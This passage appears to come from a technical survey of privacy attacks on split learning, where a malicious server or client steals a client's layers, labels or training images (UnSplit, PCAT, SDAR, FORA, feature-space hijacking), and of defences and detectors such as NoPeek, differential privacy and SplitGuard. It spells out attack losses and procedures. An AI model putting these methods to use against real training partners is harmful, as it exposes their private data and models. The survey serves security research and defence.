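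The MNIST result at a weight of 0.1 is hard to take at face value, because the copy is 1.08 points more accurate than the model it copies, or about 108 more correct digits out of 10,000. Erdoğan and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness. But the copy learned only from the client's activations, without any labels, so nothing in its training would teach it to correct the client's mistakes. Its accuracy is also higher than the 93.75% that the copy reached at the same depth without any defence. Perhaps the scores come from separate training runs, or the later layers weren't the ones a reader would naturally assume. The table still gives no sign that distance correlation protects the layers, but it can't support a claim that the copy's accuracy equals the original's to a hundredth of a point.

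### Labels and the client's last layer

Erdoğan and colleagues also try to infer the labels in a U-shaped split, for the case in which the client's final part is a single layer. The server knows the numbers h that it sent into that layer. When a gradient comes back for one training example, the server takes a stand-in for the last layer with random weights, computes the gradient that each possible label would have produced, and picks the label whose gradient is closest:

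ỹ = argmin over ỹ of MSE(∂L(f_t(h), y)/∂θ_t, ∂L(f̃_t(h), ỹ)/∂θ̃_t)

Here f_t is the client's last layer, θ_t its weights, and f̃_t and θ̃_t the server's versions of them.

Random weights are good enough because, with a linear layer and the usual softmax loss, only the true class's gradient has a negative factor, whatever the weights are. The gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − 1)h if c is the true label and p_c h otherwise. Suppose the client's layer gives three classes probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the label is class 3. The factors are then 0.245, 0.665 and −0.910. A stand-in that assigns all classes equal probability produces (0.333, 0.333, −0.667) for label 3 and (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333) for label 1. The squared distances from the true factors are about 0.18 and 2.49, so label 3 matches far better, even though the client's network gave class 2 the highest probability.

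The attack recovered every label. Since the server also has the inputs to the hidden last layer, it can train its own replacement for that layer without recovering the client's weights. Erdoğan and colleagues report that the replacement performs as well as the client's layer.

However, the formula makes the strong assumption that the server sees gradients with respect to the weights of the client's last layer. In the usual U-shaped protocol, the client sends gradients with respect to h, which the server needs to continue the backward pass. These have the form Σ p_c w_c − w_y, as in the previous section, so they depend on the client's secret weight vectors. There is no reason to expect a stand-in with different random vectors to produce a similar gradient for the right label. The perfect score therefore applies to a client that reveals its weight gradients one example at a time. If the client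 sends only what the protocol requires, the server would need another method, such as the gradient clustering that Liu and Lyu proposed.

A second layer at the client's end defeats the attack. With two layers, Gao and Zhang list the attack's accuracy as 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. The gradient at the layer next to the server passes through the hidden weights of the layer after it, so the simple pattern of signs disappears.

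### Later tests on larger networks

Several later papers use UnSplit as a baseline, but they mostly measure how well it recovers the client's data. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests it on two standard 20-layer image networks with CIFAR-10, keeping 9 to 15 layers on the client. The recovered images were unrecognisable at every cut, so the paper leaves them out. In the same paper's tests, the attack from *PCAT* produced usable images at the shallower cuts. On photographs of faces, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.70 decibels for UnSplit's images at its second layer, compared with 12.05 for *PCAT* and 17.11 for the paper's own method. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 8.70 decibels corresponds to a typical error of more than a third of the full brightness range.

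A bad image doesn't prove that the copied layers are bad. In the original Fashion-MNIST results, the mean squared error of the recovered images fell from 0.197 at depth 2 to 0.119 at depth 4, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 84.34% to 66.17%. An error of 0.197 is worse than that of a uniform grey picture, which would be about 0.125 on the same scale. An image with the right shapes but the wrong brightness can have an error this high, and the weights recovered with it may still be usable. Zhu and colleagues' general explanation for UnSplit's failure on images is that an input can match an activation without being the one that produced it. They did not measure how well UnSplit copies the client part of a 20-layer network.

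Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, adapted the attack to text. The client holds the embeddings (the table that turns each word piece, or token, into a vector) and one or more of the transformer layers that follow. The server starts from the model's published weights instead of random ones, searches for vectors that reproduce the activations, and then looks up the nearest token for each vector. With one transformer layer on the client, the attack recovered 82.57% of the tokens from GPT-2 and 43.55% from OPT, a larger model, before fine-tuning had changed any weights. After a single update by the client, it recovered 0.415% and 2.95%.

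The attack failed even though the client's weights had barely changed from the published ones. With the optimiser and learning rate that Yao and Li used, one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000005, so a server that kept the published weights would have had an almost perfect copy of the client's layers. Much of the attack's failure came from dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero during training, so that even the right weights and the right text don't reproduce the activation exactly. With dropout switched off, the attack recovered over 80% of GPT-2's tokens after the first update and over 50% of OPT's. Yao and Li conclude that split learning can protect the data of people who fine-tune language models. Even if they are right, that is almost no evidence about whether those people's layers are secret, at least early in fine-tuning.

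### What small networks can show

The UnSplit results on copying layers come from networks that were unusually favourable to the attacker. By Yao and Li's count, the CIFAR-10 network has 1.61 million parameters, but its first layer has only 1,792, which fits 64 three-by-three filters over three colour channels. Such a layer turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into about 60,000, all computed with the same 1,792 parameters, so a single image gives the server far more equations than unknowns.

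Zhu and colleagues chose networks that are harder to attack. The client parts have between 29,424 and 124,912 parameters, and at the cuts they tested, a standard 20-layer residual network sends only about 4,000 to 8,000 numbers per image. Using their own attack, they found that doubling the number of filters made the client's images easier to recover and halving it made them harder to recover. They argue that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were because the client parts were too wide and too shallow. Width and depth probably also affect how well the layers can be copied, since UnSplit learns the weights through the same guessed images, but they did not test this.

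UnSplit is good evidence against the blanket claim that a client part is safe because the server never sees its inputs. One convolution wasn't safe on MNIST, subject to the doubt about scoring. UnSplit is much weaker evidence about a client part with ten layers, and a curve through the six published depths would be a poor guide to that case, because the greyscale datasets really give only two points on it. A single first convolution is also of little use to someone who wants to steal a model, since first-layer filters tend to look alike across image networks and public models contain plenty of them. Its loss matters more to a client who relies on the layer's secrecy to protect its data.

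Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that a client can make itself safer by computing more layers, but that this does not guarantee safety. Their comparison with an earlier attack by Zecheng He and colleagues supports that caveat. In the earlier attack, the server can send images of its choice through the client part and train a decoder on the results. It matched the quality of UnSplit's recovered images after 12 queries on MNIST at depth 1 and after 71 on CIFAR-10 at depth 4. An honest client would never answer such queries, but the small numbers suggest that UnSplit does worse at deeper cuts in large part because the server has no images. A few dozen images that the server can link to the client part, directly or through their labels, might help it more than any amount of searching.

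## Experiments with a server that trains a stand-in against its own layers

UnSplit's server does not use its own half of the network, which is its most useful asset. These layers were trained together with the client part and work only with the kind of activations that the client part produces. PCAT, the "pseudo-client attack" by Gao and Zhang, uses them and a few labelled images to train a stand-in for the client part. Gao and Zhang consider a server with a commercial motive. If a data provider and a compute provider sell a split model together, a server with a copy of the client part can run the model alone and keep the client's share of the revenue.

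### Training through the server part

The basic version of the attack starts after split learning has finished. The server freezes its trained layers f_s and connects a stand-in f̃_c with random weights to them. For each of its own labelled images (x, y), it computes the loss L(f_s(f̃_c(x)), y), backpropagates the gradient through f_s and updates only the stand-in. The stand-in can reduce this loss only by producing activations that f_s classifies correctly.

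A stronger version runs during split learning:

1. The client sends its activations and labels for a batch, as usual.
2. The server picks images with the same labels from its own collection and runs them through the stand-in and then through the current server part.
3. It computes one loss for the client's batch and another for its own.
4. With the client's loss, it updates the server part and sends the client its gradients.
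5. With its own loss, it updates the stand-in and nothing else.

The stand-in never affects the server part or the returned gradients, so the attack is passive.

Step 2 includes what Gao and Zhang call label alignment. If the client's batch contains two sevens and a three, the server also trains on two sevens and a three. This keeps the stand-in's updates closer to those of the real client part. On MNIST, with 25 images per class, alignment reduced the accuracy gap between the copy and the original from 1.95 to 1.09 points. On CIFAR-10, with 100 per class, it reduced the gap from 9.06 to 6.01 points.

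The server also gets better results if it waits a little before training the stand-in, because its own layers give misleading gradients while they are untrained. With one MNIST image per class, starting at the 100th batch instead of the first raised the stand-in's accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. Gao and Zhang recommend starting when the client's accuracy begins to rise, which the server can observe because it has the labels and predictions.

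They attribute the stronger version's advantage to the series of unfinished versions of the server's part of the model, which give the stand-in a gradually changing target instead of a single final one. So which weights the server uses matters more than when it attacks. A server that saved its weights and the clients' labels at every step could presumably run the same training months later.

Neither version trains the stand-in on the client's activations or requires knowing the client part's architecture. The stand-in only has to accept an image and output as many numbers as the server part takes as input.

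### How much the attack adds

In the main tests, Gao and Zhang cut each network after its second block. Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, consists of small colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and network | Server's labelled images | Own data only | Stand-in trained afterwards | Stand-in trained alongside | Original | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
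| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 50 | 63.38% | 91.67% | 96.89% | 99.0% | 79%, then 94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 2,500 | 74.16% | 85.62% | 89.48% | 93.2% | 60%, then 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 2,000 | 13.62% | 69.8% | 73.46% | about 80.3% | 84%, then 90% |

(The last column gives the share for training afterwards, then for training alongside. The original's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet comes from a later test in the same paper.)

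The attack substantially raised the server's accuracy on all three datasets. With ten MNIST digits, one per class, accuracy rose from 51.33% when the server trained on its own data alone to 83.05% with the basic version of the attack and 90.7% with the stronger one. Gao and Zhang also copied a complete network by training on its output probabilities, but reached only 88.44% with 100 digits. A server in split learning has an advantage because it already owns the later layers.

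The server usually owns most of the network. In the CIFAR-10 test, the client part consists of four convolutions with about 260,000 parameters, less than 2% of VGG16's 14.6 million. The results are less surprising because the attacker already has most of the model and only needs to approximate the small part that is missing. The arrangement is still realistic, since split learning is meant to spare the client most of the computation.

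More data improves the attack, and on CIFAR-10 the attack needs it. The copy reached only 49.03% with 10 images per class, compared with 89.42% with 250. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it reached 45.40% with a single image per class.

The CIFAR-10 figures also vary more than the table suggests. With one block on the client, Gao and Zhang report 91.10% accuracy with 50 images per class in one test, but 86.50% with 100 images per class in another. More data should not make the copy worse, so something else must differ between the two runs. A five-point error in the copy's accuracy would change the share of the gap closed by about 26 percentage points, so "80%" on CIFAR-10 is a rough figure. The MNIST results vary less. The setting with five images per class appears in four tests, with results between 96.79% and 97.31%.

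The server's own-data baseline of 13.62% on Tiny ImageNet may be too low. Gao and Zhang say they trained the original MobileNet from random weights on 90,000 images, but an accuracy of 80% is unusually high for that set-up. If the original started from public weights trained on ImageNet, the server could have started from them too, and its baseline would have been far higher.

In the main tests, the server's images were part of the client's own training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that an attack that depends on private data defeats the point of split learning, but the method works with any labelled images for the same task. In one of the tests of defences, Gao and Zhang drew the server's images from a separate pool, and 100 digits gave a copy with 98.01% accuracy when the client used no defence. On CIFAR-10, images from the client's training set worked best, held-out CIFAR-10 images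 came next, and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes worked worst. A server with images from elsewhere should therefore get a weaker copy than the table shows, at least for photographs.

Gao and Zhang measure accuracy and not fidelity, but for a server that wants to sell predictions, accuracy is probably what counts.

### What the server part reveals about the client part

Gao and Zhang also tested servers that had no images of one class, removing the digit 3 from the server's MNIST images and deer from its CIFAR-10 images. A model trained only on the remaining images never recognised the missing class. The stand-ins from the basic attack recognised 78.91% of the threes and 51.5% of the deer, and those from the stronger attack recognised 94.95% and 70.2%. The original models recognised 99.11% and 95.2%.

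An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose the client part multiplies a single input by a secret weight of 3, and the server part classifies the result as "low" below 6, "middle" from 6 to 30, and "high" above 30. The boundaries then lie at inputs of 2 and 10. The server has two labelled inputs, 1.9 (low) and 2.1 (middle), and none from the high class. A stand-in with weight w classifies both correctly only if 1.9w < 6 < 2.1w, so w must lie between 2.86 and 3.16. This puts the second boundary, 30/w, between 9.5 and 10.5, close to the true value of 10. The server can estimate where the high class begins without any examples of it because the same weight determines both boundaries and the server's own layers contain the thresholds 6 and 30.

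Real networks work similarly, though less exactly. The server part has learned from thousands of the client's threes which combinations of features indicate a three. If training on the other nine digits teaches the stand-in to produce roughly the right features for a three, the server part can classify it. On MNIST, the copy's overall accuracy stayed above 90% even with four classes missing. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack did as well with images of three classes as the basic attack did with images of nine.

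Ordinary training on a few images does not easily explain these results, since the server's images contain no information about what a deer looks like. The results are the best evidence that the server part itself reveals what the client part does. Zhu and colleagues, who independently developed a similar attack, reach the same conclusion about the server part's weights.

Guessing the client part's architecture wrong causes only a limited loss of accuracy if the stand-in is large enough. On MNIST, with five digits per class, a stand-in with the same architecture as the client part reached 97.17% accuracy and a more complex one 97.13%, but a simpler one reached only 73.60%. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture reached 88.90%, a simpler one 87.54%, a more complex one 88.35%, and one made of residual blocks (which add their input to their output) 84.96%. The mean squared error between the stand-in's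 activations and the client's was nearly four times as high for the residual stand-in as for the one with the right architecture, but its accuracy was only four points lower. This would be expected if the server part ignores many feature directions.

The depth of the client part matters more. Gao and Zhang cut MobileNet at four points on Tiny ImageNet. As the client part grew from one convolution and one block to a much deeper one, the copy's accuracy fell from 79.01% to 78.23%, 75.33% and 68.63%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 images per class, moving one more VGG16 block to the client lowered the copy's accuracy from 91.10% to 78.57%.

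Moving the cut deeper enlarges the client part and shrinks the server part at the same time. Another of Gao and Zhang's tests partly separates the two effects. They made the client part of MobileNet deeper, or gave it more parameters, while the server apparently kept the same layers. The copy reached 74.52% against the unmodified client part, 74.75% against the deeper one and 73.70% against the one with more parameters. The added complexity made almost no difference here, so the losses at deeper cuts probably come mainly from the server having fewer trained layers to learn from. If so, a client that wants to keep its part secret should leave the server fewer layers, and making its own part more complex would achieve little. However, a single test on one network is weak evidence for a general rule.

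### When the client keeps both ends

In a U-shaped split, the server needs two stand-ins, one for the first layers and one for the last, and trains them together around its frozen middle layers. It can't align labels because it never receives the client's.

On MNIST, the client kept two blocks at the start and two layers at the end, which probably left the server a single fully connected layer. With five digits per class, the server's complete copy still reached 91.83%, which closes 80% of the gap. That is about five points less than in the two-part arrangement. The copy reached 72.30% with one digit per class and 96.98% with 25.

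The CIFAR-10 results are plausible with 10 and 100 images per class, where the copy reached 36.31% and 82.56%, but less believable with 250. There the copy reached 93.28%, slightly better than the original's 93.2% and almost four points better than the two-part attack with the same number of images, even though the U-shaped server has fewer layers and no labels. Gao and Zhang do not explain this. The smaller datasets are a safer basis for judging how well U-shaped splits resist the attack, and their results suggest that keeping the last layers on the client makes copying somewhat harder without preventing it.

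The server can also use its stand-in for the last layers to infer the client's labels. On MNIST, with five digits per class, it recovered 96.58% of them in the arrangement with two final layers, where UnSplit's label attack failed.

### Defences that act on the wrong quantity

Gao and Zhang tested three defenses the client can use: applying NoPeek, adding noise to the gradients it receives before updating its layers, and adding noise to its activations before sending them.

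| Defence | Dataset | Original: no defence → strongest | Copy: no defence → strongest | Range of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPeek | MNIST | 99.00% → 94.33% | 98.01% → 92.55% | 0.99–3.57 |
| NoPeek | CIFAR-10 | 93.2% → 62.61% | 82.77% → 55.13% | 7.47–14.22 |
| Gradient noise | MNIST | 99.00% → 84.71% | 97.31% → 80.84% | 1.69–3.87 |
| Gradient noise | CIFAR-10 | 93.20% → 73.17% | 86.50% → 68.34% | 4.83–9.03 |
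| Activation noise | Tiny ImageNet | 80.28% → 80.07% | 74.52% → 79.45% | 0.62–5.76 |

Under NoPeek, the gap between the copy and the original is 0.99 to 3.57 points on MNIST and 7.47 to 14.22 points on CIFAR-10. Gao and Zhang write that the copy stays very close to the original, but they cite only the MNIST range, and the CIFAR-10 gaps seem too large to fit that description.

But the larger gaps don't show that NoPeek works. The gap on CIFAR-10 was already 10.43 points with no defence, presumably because the server had only 20 images per class. NoPeek widened it by at most 3.79 points, at a setting that lowered the client's own accuracy by 14.56 points. At the strongest setting, NoPeek prevents theft mainly by making the client's model hardly worth stealing. The model was only 62.61% accurate, while a server with 2,500 labelled images could reach 74.16% without any attack.

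Gradient noise had much the same effect. It made the original worse, and the copy became worse along with it.

Adding noise to the activations hardly changed the original's accuracy but unexpectedly raised the copy's from 74.52% to 79.45%, within a point of the original's. Gao and Zhang attribute this to the noise slowing the client's training, which lets the stand-in keep up. Another explanation may be that a server part trained on noisy activations learns to tolerate small errors in them, including the differences between the stand-in's activations and the real ones. The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

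The same noise did protect the client's images, raising the reconstruction error about tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.369. So a client that chose its noise level by looking at reconstructed images would have made its layers easier to copy while believing it was improving its privacy.

All three defences have the same weakness against PCAT. They change what the client sends or how it learns, but the server still ends up with layers that classify the client's activations well, and PCAT uses those layers. A defence would have to make the server's layers useless without the real client layers, or keep the server from getting labelled examples of the task. The server may already lack such examples for rare medical conditions, but this is unlikely for handwritten digits.

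A more recent proposal, *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), claims to limit stand-ins to about 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. In its setting, one client provides the data and other clients, instead of a central server, train the remaining layers. A 1% chance level implies a task with about 100 classes, and a trainer with a few correctly labelled images per class could beat that by training a model from scratch. The figure therefore probably describes an attacker without such images, and if so, it does not test PCAT.

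### Matching the activations as well

To decode the client's images, the server also needs the stand-in's activations to resemble the real ones. Two later attacks pursue this goal.

Zhu and colleagues first tried a simple attack nearly identical to PCAT. The stand-in reached about the same training loss on the server's images as the real client part did on the client's. But when the server trained a decoder on the stand-in's activations and applied it to the client's activations, the reconstructed images were badly distorted. They attribute this to overfitting to the server's images. The feature directions that the server part ignores would cause the same problem even without overfitting.

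Their full attack, SDAR, adds a discriminator d, a network that learns to distinguish the stand-in's activations from the client's. The stand-in then minimises

L(f_s(f̃_c(x′)), y′) + λ · BCE(d(f̃_c(x′)), 1),

where x′ and y′ are the server's own images and labels, λ is 0.02 in the two-part tests, and BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. The second term is small when the discriminator mistakes the stand-in's activations for real ones. A second discriminator pushes the decoder towards realistic images.

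On CIFAR-10, with 15 of 20 layers on the client, SDAR reconstructed the client's images with a mean squared error of 0.0212, compared with 0.0568 for PCAT. Without the first discriminator, SDAR's error rose to 0.0579, so almost all of the improvement came from matching the activations. Without the second, the error rose only to 0.0234. Both attacks did better at shallower cuts. With nine layers on the client, the error was 0.0084 for SDAR and 0.0237 for PCAT. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of PCAT because its code wasn't public at the time.

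SDAR also assumes that the server has labelled images for the same task, though none from the client's training set. In the main tests the server had as many images as the client. With a twentieth as many, the error rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. Using a stand-in with a different architecture instead raised it to 0.0258. The attack still made progress when the client held every convolution and the server only 650 parameters. Server layers that small can offer little guidance, so most of the information must come from the client's activations.

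These figures measure the quality of the recovered images. Zhu and colleagues did not test how well the stand-in copies the client's first layers by measuring its accuracy when joined to the server's layers. In their main set-up, that accuracy would be little evidence of theft, because a server with as much labelled data as the client could train an equally good model by itself. The version with a twentieth of the data would be a fairer test.

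For a U-shaped split, the experiments test the stand-in for the last layers by using it to infer labels, and it recovers about 98% of them on CIFAR-10. But the hidden final layers consist only of an averaging step and one linear layer with 650 parameters, and the test uses images that the client's network has trained on. By the end of training, such a network has already sorted most of its training images by class before they reach the last layer, so the stand-in's accuracy on new images could well be lower than 98%.

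In the same tests, PCAT's label inference accuracy fell to chance at the deepest cut, whereas Gao and Zhang report over 92% on CIFAR-10 with a wider network and a shallower client part. PCAT's complete copy may still have worked, because its two stand-ins train together and can learn shared features that differ from the client's. The last stand-in would then work behind the first one but not behind the real client part.

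The attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, called FORA, does not use the server's part of the model. It trains the stand-in only to produce activations that look like the client's, using a discriminator and a statistical distance between the two sets of activations. It needs no labels or knowledge of the architecture, and it works in U-shaped splits without modification. However, it does need images similar to the client's. For a client training on CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it had 10,000 faces from another collection.

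On CIFAR-10, the signal-to-noise ratio of FORA's images was 25.87, 22.19, 18.93 and 10.45 decibels at the four cuts tested, compared with 22.10, 17.29, 13.18 and 11.08 for PCAT. FORA was clearly better at the first three cuts, and both attacks did badly at the last. On CelebA, FORA led at all four cuts, but its ratio was only 17.72 decibels at best and 13.00 at worst. Using faces from CelebA itself instead of the other collection raised the ratio at the second cut from 17.11 to 21.55 decibels, so the choice of images matters a good deal.

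FORA can only compare whole collections of activations, because the server never has the client's activation for an image it knows. In principle, a stand-in could match the overall mixture of activations but assign them to the wrong images, for example by swapping the regions where the client part sends cats and dogs. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* checks for this by comparing the stand-ins' features with the real client part's at the second cut. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction, was 0.810 for FORA on CIFAR-10, 0.592 for PCAT and 0.200 for UnSplit. On CelebA the values were 0.778, 0.480 and 0.333.

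FORA's stand-in is the closest imitation by this measure, but it may not be the best copy. PCAT's stand-in learns to produce features that work with the server part, and Gao and Zhang's residual stand-in kept most of its accuracy even though its features were much further from the client's. FORA's stand-in might lose more accuracy than its similarity suggests if its remaining errors fall in directions that the server part uses. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* does not report how accurate FORA's stand-in is when connected to the server part, although a server with some labelled images could measure this in minutes. The same test would also suit SDAR's stand-in, which learns from both the server part and the client's activations.

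## Experiments with a server that sends false gradients

SDAR and FORA train a stand-in until its activations look like the client's. An active server can instead push the client's activations towards those of a network the server already knows how to invert, because the client updates its layers during training with whatever gradients the server returns. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) call this feature-space hijacking in *Unleashing the Tiger*.

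### How the server steers the client part

The server needs unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's, such as faces if the client trains on faces. It does not need to know the client part's architecture or weights, or even the task. It replaces its half of the model with three networks, which it trains: an encoder f̃, which turns an image into as many numbers as the client part f sends; a decoder f̃⁻¹, which turns those numbers back into an image; and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that given activations came from the encoder rather than the client.

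In the setup phase, each time the client sends activations for a private batch X_priv, the server takes a batch X_pub of its own images and does the following:

1. It trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce its own images, with the loss MSE(f̃⁻¹(f̃(X_pub)), X_pub).
2. It trains the discriminator with the loss log(1 − D(f̃(X_pub))) + log D(f(X_priv)), which is low when D tells the two sources apart.
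3. It computes L_f = log(1 − D(f(X_priv))), which is low when D mistakes the client's activations for the encoder's, and sends the client the gradient of L_f in place of the gradient of the task loss.

During inference, the server applies its decoder to whatever the client sends. The attack also works in a U-shaped split, where the server feeds invented numbers to the client's last layers and ignores the gradients the client returns.

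As an invented example, suppose each image is a single pixel x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The server's encoder doubles x, its decoder halves the result, and the client part initially multiplies x by 5. The discriminator can tell the client's activations from the encoder's because the client's run up to 5 while the encoder's stop at 2, so the false gradients lower the client's weight until it is 2. The server can then recover the pixel by halving the activation. But if the client part also has a bias, it could end up computing 2 − 2x. Those activations would also be spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the discriminator could not tell them from the encoder's, and the decoder would return 1 − x, the negative of every image.

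Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They would prefer to minimise the distance between f(x) and f̃(x) directly, but the server does not know x, so it can only match the two collections of activations. Real images are much less symmetrical than the pixel in the example, and in practice the match is usually correct.

### How well it recovers images

Pasquini and colleagues gave the client the training images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes), and gave the server the validation images. The attack produced accurate reconstructions within about 1,000 training steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot and 3,000 on CelebA.

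The experiments covered four cuts, the deepest of which left the client a convolution and four residual blocks. The attack's final error was nearly the same at all four, although deeper client parts took longer to train. Passive attacks, by contrast, weaken as the client part grows. A hijacking server trains the client part to do something simple, so it does not have to work out what a deep one does. Keeping more layers on the client therefore offers little protection against this attack.

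The paper plots its reconstruction errors but doesn't list the values. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on detecting the attack, reports the structural similarity between original and reconstructed images when the attack runs undisturbed. This measure, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100. The attack therefore reconstructs varied colour photographs much less accurately than digits.

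The attack depends on public images, but these don't have to match the client's closely. When the client had CelebA images, a server with a more diverse collection of faces did almost as well as one with CelebA images. When the client had Tiny ImageNet and the server had STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, about 95% of the client's classes were absent from the server's data. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but were still recognisable. On MNIST, removing a digit from the server's images raised the error for that digit only slightly, except when the digit was zero.

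In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) removed all bags, the class least like the others, from the server's copy of Fashion-MNIST. The server then reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes. The client part had presumably learned to send bags to a region that the encoder used for shoes, the same kind of mismatch as the negative in the one-pixel example.

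A server can infer a single attribute of each image by replacing the decoder with a linear classifier for that attribute, provided its public images are labeled with it. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to infer the gender of the people in the client's photographs with over 90% accuracy, and they correctly identified every person in a set of 40.

### What the server learns about the layers

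When the setup phase succeeds, the server's own encoder approximates the client part. If the decoder turns both f(x) and f̃(x) back into x, the two must agree at least in the features that the decoder uses. But the server imposed those features, so the client never learns the layers that honest training would have produced, and if it started from valuable weights, the false gradients overwrite them. The papers on UnSplit and PCAT both say that hijacking can't steal the client part because it destroys the original task, and they are right about the layers themselves.

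The server could still end up with a working model. To reassure a suspicious client in a U-shaped split, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the server train a dummy network on the client's activations, using the honest gradients that the client's last layers send back. This is easier in a two-part split, because the client sends its labels. The dummy network learns the client's task from the client's labelled data. Since the hijacked client part behaves like the encoder, the server could build a complete classifier by connecting the encoder to the dummy network and, in a U-shaped split, training a last layer of its own.

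Nobody seems to have measured how good this classifier would be. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) provide indirect evidence in *SplitGuard*, an earlier detection paper. They trained client parts on random labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the activations. It reached 91.54% on MNIST and 28.88% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with an honestly trained client part (92.13% and 28.26%). Activations that keep enough detail to reconstruct an image should keep at least as much information about its class. The hijacker starts with no labelled images, so its own-data baseline is no better than guessing, and even a mediocre classifier would be a gain.

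A server might combine the two kinds of attack by training honestly at first, saving its layers, and then hijacking the client part to recover the client's images. With the labels, these images would be the auxiliary data that PCAT needs to rebuild the client part as it was before the hijacking. This is speculative. All the published hijacking attacks begin with a freshly initialised client part, and Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues caution that the attacks may not work easily on one that has already learned its task.

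### A client that hijacks

Pasquini and colleagues also describe a different attack, in which a malicious client in a multi-client U-shaped split tries to learn what another client's data look like. The client trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, to increase the probability that the whole split model assigns to the target class. In alternate steps, it submits the generated images under a dummy label to make the real class harder to distinguish in the honest clients' training.

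The server's layers would also update on the generator's steps, so the client multiplies the gradient it sends by 0.00001 to make that update negligible, then multiplies the returned gradient by 100,000 to restore its scale. With ten honest clients and one malicious one, the generator produced typical examples of the target classes on MNIST and on a small set of faces after 10,000 steps.

The attack recovers neither layers nor individual training images. The scaling trick is more relevant to recovering hidden layers, because it lets a client obtain gradients without its own queries changing the server part. As the mathematical results showed, weight updates are one of the main obstacles to reconstructing the server part from gradients. But the trick can't prevent updates caused by other clients, and an optimiser with momentum would keep changing the weights for a while because of earlier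 gradients. The trick also requires the client to compute the loss, so it can't be used in the two-part arrangement.

### Noise and distance correlation

NoPeek does little against hijacking. Its penalty on distance correlation competes with the server's loss, and the server controls the size of that loss. On MNIST, a penalty weight of 100 did not weaken the attack. A weight of 10,000 stopped it, but would also have stopped the client from learning anything useful from an honest server. When the server multiplied its loss by 25, even the extreme weights failed to stop the attack.

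Gawron and Stubbings tried differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the trained weights. Before each update, the client clips the gradients for its weights and adds random noise to them. A smaller value of the parameter ε makes the limit stricter and requires more noise.

Without noise, the attack on MNIST succeeded within 10,000 steps. With ε = 10, it had largely failed by then, but after 100,000 steps the reconstructions had very low error. With ε = 0.5, the error was still much higher after 100,000 steps, though it was falling steadily. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay" the attack. They show this for ε = 10, but for ε = 0.5 the conclusion assumes that the error would keep falling.

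The conclusion is plausible anyway, because differential privacy protects against someone who studies the trained model's weights. The hijacker reads activations, which must carry information about each image for the model to classify it. Compressing the images before training helped more. When Gawron and Stubbings kept only two or four principal components of each CelebA image, the people in the reconstructions were no longer identifiable. This compression also limits what an honest server can learn.

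### Catching the server

A delay is still useful if it gives the client time to notice the attack. To detect it, SplitGuard uses the fact that the hijacker's loss contains no labels. The client can't rely on asking the server to test the model's accuracy, because the server could answer with the dummy network.

From time to time, the client sends a batch with random labels and discards the resulting update. An honest server returns gradients for this fake batch that are larger than usual and point in a different direction, since they pull the model away from the task. A hijacker's gradients stay much the same. The client collects the gradients from fake batches in a set F and the others in R, and splits R at random into R₁ and R₂. With θ for the angle between the sums of two sets and d for the difference between their average lengths, it computes

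S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)],

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A sigmoid function then turns S into a score between 0 and 1. In the tests, scores below 0.9 counted as suspicious, which corresponds to S below about 0.31.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek ran 100 first epochs with a hijacker and with an honest server on each of four datasets, with a tenth of the batches fake. They compared rules that react to a single low score, to a low average of the last 10 or 20 scores, or to a majority vote among groups of five scores. Every rule caught every hijacker. (Even a perfect record in 100 runs is compatible with missing up to about 3% of attacks.) The rules differ in how often they accuse an honest server:

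| Detector | False alarms: MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average point of detection in the first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, single score | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| SplitGuard, last 10 scores | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| SplitGuard, last 20 scores | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% | 24–33% |
| SplitGuard, vote | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |
| SplitOut, 1% of client's data | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | about 1% |
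| SplitOut, 50% of client's data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1–1.5% |

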